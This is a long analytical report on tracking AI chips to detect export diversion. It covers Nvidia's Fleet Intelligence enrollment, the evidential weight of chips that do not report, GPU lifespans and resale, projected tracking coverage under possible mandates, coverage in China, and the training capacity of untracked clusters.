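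Nvidia could reserve new drivers for enrolled owners, since every Nvidia GPU needs a driver, the program that lets the server use it. But the old driver keeps working, and an owner running the same AI model every day may be content with it for years. An enrolled customer could also pass the new driver to someone else. Withholding security fixes would be a particularly bad idea because it would leave lawful owners open to attack, while the people it was meant to pressure could often get the fixes anyway.

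### Isolated networks and owners who opt out

Some lawful owners, such as military laboratories, keep their servers off the internet. Nvidia's *Usage* manual describes an offline mode of Fleet Intelligence for them, in which the program collects data for a set period and saves it in a file on the owner's machine. The owner could edit that file before handing it over, so it can't replace an inspection.

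An owner with an internet connection can also leave the service at any time. One command stops the program, and another deletes its login details so that it sends no more data. Nvidia would therefore have to keep checking that customers were still enrolled.

According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a guide for programmers, the service records when an owner enrolled each machine and when the machine left the list. The report can also include the chips' serial numbers and the machine's public internet address, city and country.

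Owners can download this list with a digital signature from Nvidia that auditors can check with free software. Nvidia's *Reports* guide explains that a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the list and that nobody has altered it since. The list can still be incomplete, because an owner can filter it by location, group or tag before downloading it, and chips that the owner never enrolled won't appear. BIS would do better to get the full list from Nvidia and compare it with sales records.

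### What does it mean if a chip doesn't report?

Owners with the most to hide are the least likely to install the tool, so a chip that reports is less suspicious. Failing to report doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, though.

Suppose an investigator has the serial numbers of 1 million chips, and 3% of them are diverted, which is about Epoch AI's median estimate for the share of world computing power that is smuggled. Suppose 95% of lawful owners install the tool, but only 5% of the holders of diverted chips do, perhaps because they bought used servers without knowing their history. For simplicity, assume every owner has the same number of chips.

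1. There are 970,000 lawful chips, and 5% of them, or 48,500, don't report.
2. There are 30,000 diverted chips, and 95% of them, or 28,500, don't report.
3. In total, 77,000 chips don't report, and 28,500 of those, or 37%, are diverted.

So even with excellent take-up, most of the missing chips belong to lawful owners. If *d* is the share of all chips that are diverted, the general formula is:

chance that a non-reporting chip is diverted = 0.95*d* ÷ (0.95*d* + 0.05(1 − *d*))

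| Share of all chips that are diverted | Chance that a non-reporting chip is diverted | Chance that a reporting chip is diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 3% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% |

The lowest rate might suit the chips of an American hyperscaler, where a missing report almost always has an innocent cause. A rate of 20% might suit small batches sold through resellers with a poor record. A missing report from one of these batches would be a good reason to visit, but one in six accusations based on such reports would still be wrong.

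These figures depend heavily on how many lawful owners take part. If 3% of chips are diverted and lawful take-up is 95%, there is a 37% chance that a non-reporting chip has been diverted. That chance falls to 9% if lawful take-up is 70%, and rises to 75% if it is 99%. Whether smugglers' customers install the tool matters much less. If none of them did, the 37% would rise only to 38%.

In November 2026, so few chips were enrolled that a missing report was almost no evidence of diversion. If 0.6% of lawful chips and no diverted chips were enrolled, a missing report would raise the probability that a chip had been diverted from 3% to only 3.02%.

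An investigator could improve on this by ruling out innocent explanations. Owners could declare chips that are broken, isolated from the internet or still in a warehouse, as the H200s in Hong Kong reportedly were. A chip that reports from Johor for a year and then stops is also a much better lead than one that never enrolled, because the investigator has a last known location and an account holder to question.

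### Objections from owners and from China

The worry that tracking could reveal chips' locations to an attacker also applies to Fleet Intelligence. The service gathers the software versions of many servers in one place and, since version 1.1, has checked them for known security flaws, so a break-in could expose the servers' weaknesses too. Nvidia replies that the program's code is public, that the program can't change a server's settings, and that owners can inspect the data it collects. These are good answers to the fear of a hidden function, but they don't remove the risk of a break-in at Nvidia.

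Owners may also object to how much Nvidia would learn about their business. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service collects data on how heavily each chip is used and keeps it for 365 days by default, though owners can change that period. Most of this data is unnecessary for a register of chips, so a simpler program that sent only the chip's identity, holder and location would address much of this objection.

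China's objection is harder to settle. On July 31, 2025, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways to get into a chip) in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and repeated in its December announcement that its GPUs had no hardware tracking or kill switches.

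An optional program with public code is very different from a secret function in a chip. But the Chinese government could object to the program even without suspecting a backdoor, because the software would show an American company where Chinese computing power is. Nvidia also hasn't said whether it would share the data with BIS outside of audits.

If Chinese owners refuse to take part, take-up among lawful owners worldwide cannot reach 95%. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had lawfully bought about 1.9 million Nvidia chips, nearly a fifth of all the AI chips Nvidia had sold, though only about 3% of the computing power measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). An investigator would have to exclude those chips before treating a missing report as suspicious, which again requires sales records showing which serial numbers went to China legally.

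## How long do AI chips stay in use?

Most AI chips sold since 2023 will probably stay in use for four to eight years. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years, which looks slightly low given what people were paying for old chips in 2026. Published estimates run from two years to ten, partly because "lifespan" can mean any of four things:

- Physical life: how long the chip works before it breaks beyond repair.
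- Accounting life: the number of years over which the owner spreads the chip's cost in its accounts.
- Economic life: how long the chip earns more than it costs to power and house.
- First ownership: how long the original buyer keeps the chip.

### Failure rates

The best-known failure figure comes from Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and faulty GPU memory caused another 72, which together come to about 9 stoppages a year for every 100 chips. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), David Bader, a professor of data science, also gives a figure of about 9%, but as the share of GPUs that fail each year.

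But Meta counted interruptions, not permanent chip failures. Zeoli points out that most memory errors go away after a restart, when the chip swaps the faulty row of memory for a spare one.

A newer study, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), counted replacements among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days at a University of Illinois computing centre. The A100s had 14,821 serious errors, but staff replaced only four of them, along with two H100s. That works out to 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year.

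With only two replacements, the true rate for H100s could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. These chips were also under less strain than many, with liquid cooling and average utilisation of 41% to 51%. Still, even 3% is well below 9%. The researchers found no sign that errors became more common as the chips aged, though two and a half years may be too short to detect an increase.

Heavier use doesn't seem to make chips fail much more often. According to Zeoli, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s (the generation before the A100) at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, which the chip can't correct.

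Some reported failure rates are far higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM clusters with hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month. Many of these failures needed a repair by the vendor, which takes a chip out of service only temporarily. If every failure had been permanent, those clusters would have lost between a fifth and almost half of their machines each year.

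Cloud companies' retirement dates also suggest long physical lives. Microsoft withdrew its V100 machines in September 2025, roughly eight years after the chip's launch, and Google shut down its last P100s, an older model, in September 2026. *On GPU Depreciation*, by the computing-price tracker Ornn, infers service lives of seven to nine years from Microsoft's dates. That is too long for a typical chip because it counts from the model's launch. A V100 bought in 2020 was only five years old when Microsoft withdrew it.

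### Depreciation periods

Depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over the years its owner expects to use it. If an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, depreciation lowers reported profit by $6,667 a year over six years, or by $13,333 a year over three.

The large cloud companies used periods of three to four years in 2020 and six years by about 2023, according to *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned web page. Amazon went back to five years for AI-related servers in January 2025. One company's cut is weak evidence for the page's conclusion that the industry is converging on five years, and Zeoli still gave six as the usual figure in September 2026. Neoclouds tend to use four or five years, according to SiliconANGLE.

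Investors care a lot about this choice. Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reported. The research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated.

The dispute matters less for a register of chips than it seems. If Burry is right, the companies' reported profits are too high, but they can keep using a chip after its value in the accounts reaches zero.

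### When does it pay to switch off an H100?

An owner who is only trying to make money should keep a chip running while its rent covers its running costs. The purchase price no longer matters, because the owner has already spent it. For an H100 in a rented data centre, the sum looks like this:

1. Start with power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment at 1,453 watts. With 30% more for cooling and a price of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour (both assumptions), electricity costs about $0.15 an hour.
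2. Add hosting. Zeoli puts it at $0.36 an hour for an A100. An H100 needs about 1.57 times as much power, so if the data centre charges by power, hosting costs about $0.57.
3. The total is $0.72 an hour, leaving out staff and repairs.
4. Allow for idle time. If customers rent the chip 70% of the time, the break-even rent is $0.72 ÷ 0.7, or about $1.03 an hour.

In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual neocloud transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price and 70% use, an H100 earned about $10,500 a year more than it cost to run. The rental price would have to fall by another 62% before the owner would save money by switching the chip off.

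The threshold is lower for a company that owns its building and has space to spare. Switching the chip off saves it only the cost of electricity, so it should keep the chip running until the rental price falls to about $0.22 an hour.

How soon H100 rents might reach $1.03 depends on which past prices one extrapolates:

| Date | Short-term or index price per hour | One-year contract per hour |
|---|---|---|
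| 2023 | More than $8 (summer) | About $3 |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Low $2s |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | – |
| October 2025 | – | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | – | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | $2.75 to $3.28 | – |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | – |

The short-term price of renting an H100 has fallen by about 28% a year since summer 2023, when the chips were extremely scarce. If that continued, the rent would reach $1.03 in late 2029, when a chip bought in 2023 would be about six years old. Prices for one-year contracts have fallen much more slowly, and rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026.

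The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and in September 2026 the price was $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. If H100 rents fell at that rate, they wouldn't reach $1.03 until late 2031. The A100 still rents for well above its own break-even price, about $0.59 on Zeoli's costs. CoreWeave has signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

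### Shortages keep old chips running

The case for short lives looked stronger in December 2025. In a report carried by SpaceDaily, Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, warned that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. Burry estimated that they realistically last two or three years.

By March 2026, about three and a half years after the H100's launch, a used one cost $18,500, about a quarter less than the $25,000 that Nvidia had charged on average for chips of that generation. The A100 lost 84% of its launch price, but that took nearly six years.

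A shortage of new chips explains at least part of the difference. On September 7, 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier. A Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), says companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips were turning to H100s. Memory was also scarce, and new AI chips need a lot of it, while old chips already have theirs installed.

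Demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may also help keep older chips in use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest suitable open model does a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one, and argues that demand for open models keeps older GPUs useful. Ornn has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on chip rental markets, but the rise in rental prices fits its argument.

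These conditions could reverse quickly. If chipmakers caught up with demand, rents for old chips could fall even if the chips were working perfectly.

### Power limits push them out

Many data centres can't get more electricity, so an old chip is worth running there only if it earns more than a new one would with the same power. That is much harder than covering its own costs. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, warns that this can make an older chip uneconomical long before it fails.

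Take a data centre with 1 megawatt for its computing equipment, and the rents of September 7, 2026:

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with surrounding equipment | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| Chips per megawatt | 688 | 478 |
| Rent per chip per hour | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Income per hour when fully rented | $2,257 | $3,227 |

At 70% use, replacing the H100s would bring in about $6 million more a year. The new chips would cost about $21.5 million, or $45,000 each, including their share of the rack. The switch would take 3.6 years to pay for itself, so many owners would wait.

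Selling the 688 old H100s at $18,500 each would raise $12.7 million and cut the payback time to about a year and a half. A strong second-hand market therefore encourages first owners to sell their chips sooner, but it also keeps those chips in use for longer. The owner also has to be able to buy the B200s, which wasn't easy in 2026.

Each new generation of chips adds to the pressure to replace older ones that still work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit calculations doubles about every 1.4 years. At that rate, a new chip is about seven times as fast as a four-year-old one. Working machines have been scrapped for this reason before. According to the blogger Goedecke, it is why the Titan supercomputer was replaced by its successor, Summit.

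### Three survival curves

A survival curve gives the share of chips still running at each age, whoever owns them. No company publishes one for AI chips, so the three below are guesses, though the evidence above constrains them. Each combines a physical failure rate of 1% a year, a little above the rate for the Illinois H100s, with a typical age of economic retirement:

share still running after *t* years = 0.99^*t* × 0.5^((*t* ÷ *m*)^4)

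*m* is the age by which owners have retired half of the chips that haven't failed. The exponent sets how closely retirements cluster around that age. We chose 4, which puts 90% of economic retirements in the middle curve between about three and nine years.

| Age in years | Short life (*m* = 4) | Middle (*m* = 6) | Long life (*m* = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 94% | 97% | 98% |
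| 3 | 78% | 93% | 96% |
| 4 | 48% | 84% | 92% |
| 5 | 18% | 68% | 86% |
| 6 | 3% | 47% | 76% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 26% | 62% |
| 8 | 0% | 10% | 46% |

The short curve applies if new chips are plentiful and electricity is scarce. The middle curve applies if rents fall about as fast as short-term H100 prices have since 2023, and the long curve applies if they fall as slowly as A100 rents have.

For chips already in service, the short curve looks wrong. It implies that only 3% of the A100s sold in 2020 were still running in 2026. But according to Goedecke, Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. CoreWeave has also promised A100s until 2029, which it would be unlikely to do if nearly all of them were about to go out of service.

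Research papers provide a rough check on the curves for older chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that the number of AI papers mentioning the V100 will fall by 34% in 2026, while mentions of the A100 stay flat. Most V100s are now six to nine years old. In a chip's seventh year, the middle curve loses 45% of the remaining chips and the long curve 18%, so the projected 34% fall lies between the two. Papers are a poor stand-in for commercial use, though, since universities often keep old machines longer than companies do.

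I would use the middle curve for most purposes and the long one for chips whose owners have cheap power. Unless the failure rate is very high, it matters less than the retirement age. If 9% of chips really did fail permanently each year, 45% would be left after five years on the middle curve, instead of 68%.

### Resale

A chip stays in the survival curve when it changes owners, but the move can make it much harder to trace. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual time from delivery to decommissioning at about three years, in line with warranties. That is hard to reconcile with clouds still renting out chips launched eight years ago.

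Part of the explanation may be that a large cloud company can move an old chip to other work instead of selling it. SiliconANGLE describes chips being used for training in their first two years, for answering users' requests in the next two, and then for less urgent jobs such as overnight data analysis. A company that only trains models has fewer other uses for an old chip. Google has mostly kept its TPUs for itself, so they have had little chance to reach a second owner.

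Cao and colleagues also show that an ordinary buyer can build a working cluster entirely from second-hand parts. In 2024 they built one with 128 V100s for about $32,000, roughly the list price of one new H100. They tested each chip before installing it, kept 10% extra as spares, and ran the cluster for a year. By March 2026 the same machine would have cost $22,000.

| Chip | Launch price | Second-hand price, March 2026 |
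|---|---|---|
| V100 (16 GB) | $10,000 | $60 |
| A100 (40 GB) | $12,000 | $1,900 |
| H100 | – | $18,500 |

The used prices are for the GPU alone. They come partly from eBay listings, so a data centre selling thousands of chips at once might get less.

Suppose a cloud company retires 100,000 H100s, scraps 20,000 and sells the rest through brokers in lots of 128, each to a different buyer. A regulator would then have to find 625 owners instead of asking one company. Together, those owners would hold 80,000 H100 equivalents, about an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025. All of these sales could be legal, although a sale to a new user abroad may need a licence.

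Old chips may also tend to leave the country. Cao and colleagues found that V100s use so much energy for each word they generate that they make financial sense only where electricity is cheap. A chip that has become unprofitable in Virginia could still make money somewhere with cheaper power, and its first owner may have no reason to ask where the broker is sending it.

### Scrapping

There seems to be no public count of scrapped AI chips. Low prices suggest that many V100s are close to being scrapped, because testing, packing and shipping a $60 card may cost more than the sale brings in. Losing software support can also end a chip's useful life. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from the new version of CUDA, its programming software. Owners can keep using the older version, but newer AI programs may not work with it.

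A register would need proof of destruction, because an owner could report a chip as scrapped and then sell it. The register would also become inaccurate if honest owners threw chips away without reporting it. On the middle curve, 320,000 of every million chips have left service after five years. If nobody removed them from the register, an inspector would find nearly a third of the chips missing even if no one had diverted any.

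## What share of AI computing power would be tracked after a mandate, and when?

Suppose a mandate required tracking for every AI chip sold anywhere from January 1, 2027. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, tracked chips would make up about 63% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 95% after three. But most of the chips sold before the mandate would still be running at the end of 2029, with about 41 million H100e of computing power, down from 50 million when the mandate began.

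A rule covering only exported chips, like the Chip Security Act, would track a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power, at most about 23% unless a larger share of new chips were exported.

### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published a projection of this share. The nearest thing is a timetable in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware. The timetable gives 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for "sufficiently widespread deployment". Ansari credits these figures to *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al., CNAS, 2024).

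The timetable is for mechanisms more ambitious than tracking. Ansari applies it to chips that count their own calculations, and the CNAS design has a hardened module that can stop a chip from working without a valid licence. CNAS thought firmware updates could add early versions of this licensing to exported chips sooner. Ansari doesn't say what share of chips would count as "sufficiently widespread".

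### The formula

Coverage share is tracked computing power divided by all computing power in use. After a mandate, the tracked part consists of new chips that comply, plus old chips that owners have retrofitted or declared:

coverage share = (*c* × *N* + *r* × *O*) ÷ (*N* + *O*)

- *N* is the computing power of all chips sold since the mandate began and still running, whether or not they comply.
- *O* is the computing power of all chips sold before the mandate and still running.
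- *c* is the fraction of *N* that is tracked.
- *r* is the fraction of *O* that owners have retrofitted or declared in a way a regulator can check.

*N* and *O* are measured in H100e and change over time. The untracked share is 1 minus the coverage share. The untracked amount is (1 − *c*) × *N* + (1 − *r*) × *O*.

### The simplest case

Assume that the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, no chip ever retires, every new chip is tracked and no old chip is. If there are 100 units of computing power when the mandate begins, there are 250 a year later. The original 100 are still untracked, so the untracked share is 100 ÷ 250, or 40%. After *t* years it is:

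untracked share = 1 ÷ 2.5^*t*

That gives 16% after two years and 6% after three.

Now suppose that sales stop growing on the day the mandate begins and stay at that day's rate. A stock growing 2.5-fold a year is adding new chips at a yearly rate of about 92% of its size at any given moment (the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92). The 100 old units would therefore gain 92 new ones each year:

untracked share = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.92 × *t*)

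Most AI computing power would be tracked within two years of a mandate, even if annual sales stopped growing, because recent sales are so large compared with everything sold before. In that case, the untracked share would be 52% after one year, 35% after two and 27% after three.

By these formulas, coverage after four years would be roughly 97% with steady growth and 79% with flat sales. If the four years of deployment in Ansari's timetable just means four years of new sales, "sufficiently widespread" would mean coverage somewhere in that range.

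### Using actual sales and retirement

The extrapolated total of 40 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026 includes about 9 million from July to September. If sales kept growing at the same rate, the total would reach about 51 million by the end of the year, and annual sales would be 82 million H100e in 2027, 206 million in 2028 and 515 million in 2029.

The base case uses the middle survival curve, in which half of the chips have left service after about six years. It assumes that companies sell all of each year's chips at midyear. It also assumes that tracking starts on January 1, 2027, and covers every new chip in the world but no older ones. No real law could start that soon, but the date gives a benchmark for measuring delay.

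| | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips still running (million H100e) | 50 | 49 | 46 | 41 |
| New chips running (million H100e) | 0 | 82 | 286 | 793 |
| Untracked share | 100% | 37% | 14% | 5% |

The results are close to those of the simplest case, because the stock has recently grown at nearly the same rate as sales and few old chips go out of use within three years.

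The 2029 figures depend on fast growth that seems more likely than not to slow by then, so the 5% is probably too low. At the B200's 836 watts per H100e, including surrounding equipment, the new chips sold in 2027 to 2029 would need about 670 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the United States. Later chips will need less power for the same work, but even half that would be an enormous amount of power capacity to build in three years.

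Chips also take time to install. If they go into service three months after they are sold, the untracked share of computing power in use at the end of 2027 would be 47% instead of 37%. By the end of 2029, the difference would be only about one percentage point.

The untracked share also depends on the unit. According to Epoch AI, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so in the simplest case only 22% of that capacity would be untracked after one year. The untracked share is higher when counted in chips rather than H100e, so an inspector who has to visit every old chip should expect more work than the share of computing power suggests.

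### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption in the base case. The last column gives the untracked amount, including any new chips that escape the rule.

| Scenario | Untracked share, end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | Untracked amount, end of 2029 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 37% | 14% | 5% | 41 |
| No chips retire | 38% | 15% | 6% | 51 |
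| Chips retire early (short-life curve) | 36% | 12% | 3% | 25 |
| Sales grow 1.5-fold a year | 46% | 24% | 13% | 41 |
| Sales stay flat | 52% | 34% | 24% | 41 |
| Rule starts a year later | 100% | 38% | 14% | 120 |
| Rule covers only exported chips | 86% | 80% | 78% | 650 |
| Chinese-made chips are outside the rule | 41% | 18% | 10% | 81 |
| 80% of new computing power complies | 50% | 31% | 24% | 200 |
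| Owners retrofit half of the old computing power | 19% | 7% | 2% | 21 |
| Five hyperscalers declare all their old chips | 11% | 4% | 1% | 12 |

**Retirement** hardly affects the untracked share. Assuming the short-life curve instead of no retirement lowers that share in 2029 by three percentage points, but it halves the amount of untracked computing power. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a recent chip design's release and its last use in training a leading model. That figure is a poor guide to retirement because chips can move to other work.

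**Sales growth** has the opposite effect, changing the untracked share a lot but not the untracked amount, because every new chip in these rows is tracked. The gap between 5% and 24% in 2029 comes entirely from how many new chips companies sell.

**The export-only rule** would cover the smallest share of the world's AI computing power. It could reach at most 23%, because 72% of computing power ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and about 5% came from Chinese makers. If the Chip Security Act passed at the end of 2026 and Commerce took the full year to write its rule, coverage would be about 20% at the end of 2029, even with perfect compliance.

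Most of the uncovered chips would be in American data centres, so the gap matters much less for catching smugglers than for counting the world's chips. Coverage of American chips abroad would follow the same path as in the base case, but a year later.

Perfect compliance is also doubtful. Huizenga's June text would let Commerce vary the required mechanism by region and by party according to the risk of diversion. That is sensible for enforcement, but the chips of a company facing only light checks might not meet the standard for a tracked chip.

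**Partial compliance** sets a minimum for the untracked share, which the base case does not have. If 80% of new computing power complies, the untracked share can fall towards 20% but never below it, no matter how long the rule runs or how fast sales grow.

**Chinese-made chips** have a smaller effect because they make up only about 5% of recent sales, though that share could rise. Ansari warns that hardware rules depend on chip manufacturing being concentrated in a few places, and that the time to take advantage of that concentration is running out while the more advanced mechanisms still need years of research.

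The **retrofit** row assumes that two-thirds of the old computing power has usable keys, as it did at the end of 2025, and that owners install the check on three-quarters of that portion, or half of the old stock, by the end of 2027. For simplicity, it also assumes that retrofitted chips retire at the same rate as the rest.

**Declaration** by a few owners could achieve more than that. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If they still hold that share at the end of 2026, their verified declarations would leave about 15 million H100e of old computing power to find. This would include the smuggled chips, which are the hardest to find.

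### A small share can be a large amount

As total computing power grows, the untracked share falls quickly, even if every old chip stays in use. In the simplest case, the share halves in about nine months. The amount of untracked computing power falls much more slowly, because an old chip stays untracked until it is retired or its owner retrofits or declares it. Retirement alone halves that amount in nearly five years on the middle survival curve, about three on the short curve, and almost seven on the long one.

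In the base case, only 5% of AI computing power is untracked at the end of 2029, but that is still 41 million H100e, about twice as much as companies had sold in total by the end of 2025.

The tracked share of computing power is a good guide to the chance that a randomly chosen AI task is running on a tracked chip. Estimating how large a hidden project could be requires knowing the total amount of untracked computing power and how many untracked chips one group could bring together.

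Retrofitting half of the old chips would halve both the share and the amount of computing power that is untracked. Growth would halve the share within nine months anyway, so a regulator who cares only about the share might reasonably wait. A retrofit is more useful to a regulator who cares about the amount, because retirement of old chips would take almost five years to halve it.

The amount of untracked computing power can grow while its share of the total falls. In 2027, about 1.3 million H100e of old chips retire in the base case, while companies sell 82 million H100e of new ones. The untracked amount therefore grows if more than 1.6% of the new computing power escapes tracking. By 2029, that threshold is below 1%. Chinese-made chips alone exceed it, so a rule that leaves them out can't stop the world's untracked computing power from growing unless many old chips are also retrofitted or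 declared.

With 80% compliance, untracked computing power grows fourfold in three years, from 50 million to 200 million H100e, while its share of the total falls from 100% to 24%. A government could truthfully report rapid progress in tracking every year even as the untracked amount kept rising.

### The cost of delay

If the rule starts a year late, the untracked share of AI computing power follows the same path a year later, reaching 38% at the end of 2028 instead of 2027. The gap between the on-time and delayed shares then narrows, because both fall towards zero.

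In the base case, a one-year delay raises the untracked stock on the day the rule starts from 50 million to 130 million H100e. The extra chips stay in that stock for as long as they keep working, so it would still be 120 million H100e at the end of 2029, nearly three times as large as without the delay.

If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the general rule for a delay of *d* years is:

untracked stock when the rule starts = today's stock × 2.5^*d*

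This is about 8% for each month of delay. An average month in 2027 would add nearly 7 million H100e, about as much as all the AI computing power sold before 2025.

Drafters added six months to the Chip Security Act's original deadline, which could let about 12 million more H100e leave without a tracking mechanism. This estimate assumes that companies sell about 50 million H100e worldwide in the second half of 2027 and that an export rule covers 23% of them.

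Waiting for better hardware would leave far more chips untracked. During the 18 months to 4 years that CNAS estimated for development, the stock would grow between 4-fold and 39-fold. The upper figure is hard to believe for the same reasons as the sales forecast for 2029, but even 4-fold growth is enough reason to start with a simple check. Starting a weak location check in 2027 and a stronger one in 2029 would leave fewer chips with no check than waiting until 2029 to start the strong one.

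Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also says, without giving numbers, that old hardware becomes harder to replace or retrofit as more of it is produced.

Past sales show how much difference an early start can make. BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023. By the end of the month before, companies had sold just over 1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which covered only Nvidia and Google at that point. If a worldwide rule had required tracking for every new chip from then on, the older chips would have made up:

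- about 21% of all computing power sold by the end of September 2024
- about 6% a year later
- less than 3% by the end of September 2026

If BIS had required tracking in 2023, the untracked stock would be about 1 million H100e today instead of more than 40 million. This comparison is a little unfair to BIS because it had no ready-made location tool to require then, though it could have started with sales records.

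### Why China's coverage would be different

Even when a high share of the world's AI computing power is tracked, the tracked share in one country can be very low. A country's share depends on where its new chips come from and how fast its stock is growing. China is the clearest example, because many of its chips come from Chinese makers or smugglers.

Suppose a rule had required tracking for every American chip sold from the start of 2025, wherever it went, and that smugglers had managed to evade it. At the end of that year, China's stock would have looked roughly like this:

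| Chips in China, end of 2025 | H100e (millions) | Tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 0.90 | No |
| Smuggled | 0.66 | No |
| Foreign chips bought lawfully before 2025 | 0.38 | No |
| Nvidia H20s bought lawfully in 2025 | 0.08 | Yes |

Tracking would have covered about 4% of the computing power in China. It would have covered about 60% worldwide, because chips sold that year provided two-thirds of all the computing power in existence, and only a small part of that two-thirds came from Chinese-made or smuggled chips.

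The uncertainty about smuggling makes little difference to coverage in China, which would have been between about 3% and 5% at either end of Epoch AI's range.

Trade policy matters much more. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule allowing H200 sales to China could permit exports of up to 1 million chips. Adding a million tracked H200s to the table would raise coverage in China from 4% to 36%. The world figure would hardly change, and it wouldn't change at all if Nvidia would otherwise have sold the same amount of computing power elsewhere.

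That 36% depends on the Chinese government letting the chips in and allowing them to report their locations. Over the longer term, China is moving towards chips that an American rule can't cover. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 90% before the export controls. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that it had fallen to 50%.

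Growth in other countries' computing power does not raise coverage in a country that has stopped buying chips. If a country's companies hold 100,000 H100e of old chips and never buy more, its coverage will stay at zero until someone retrofits or declares those chips, even after world coverage passes 90%.

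## What AI can be trained or run on chips that stay untracked?

Someone with 10,000 untracked H100s in one place could train a model on the scale of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, in about three months. That training run would probably use less than 1% of the computation in the largest runs at the end of 2026. But the same chips could also run about 40,000 AI agents at once, using a model that anyone can download. The best downloadable models are only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and the chips running them don't need to be in the same building.

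### How much training can a cluster do?

The amount of computation in a training run is:

training operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, largely because chips spend time waiting for data. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days:

1. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 can do 10^20.
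2. At 40% utilisation, they actually do 4 × 10^19 a second.
3. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^26 operations.

| H100s | Operations in 90 days | Models of similar scale | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | Well below GPT-4 (2023), at about 2 × 10^25 | 2 MW |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), at 3.4 × 10^25 | 19 MW |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | Between Claude Opus 4 (2025), at 1.5 × 10^26, and Grok 4 (2025), at 5 × 10^26 | 190 MW |

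Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double these totals. The figures for the models are rough because developers seldom publish them. Epoch AI inferred its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comments about cost, and gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

Even less is public about the leading models of 2026. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10^27 operations by the end of 2026. A run that size would take 90 days on 1.6 million H100s, which together have slightly more computing power than the largest known data centre.

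The trend is only a rough guide, since better models don't always take more computation to train. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

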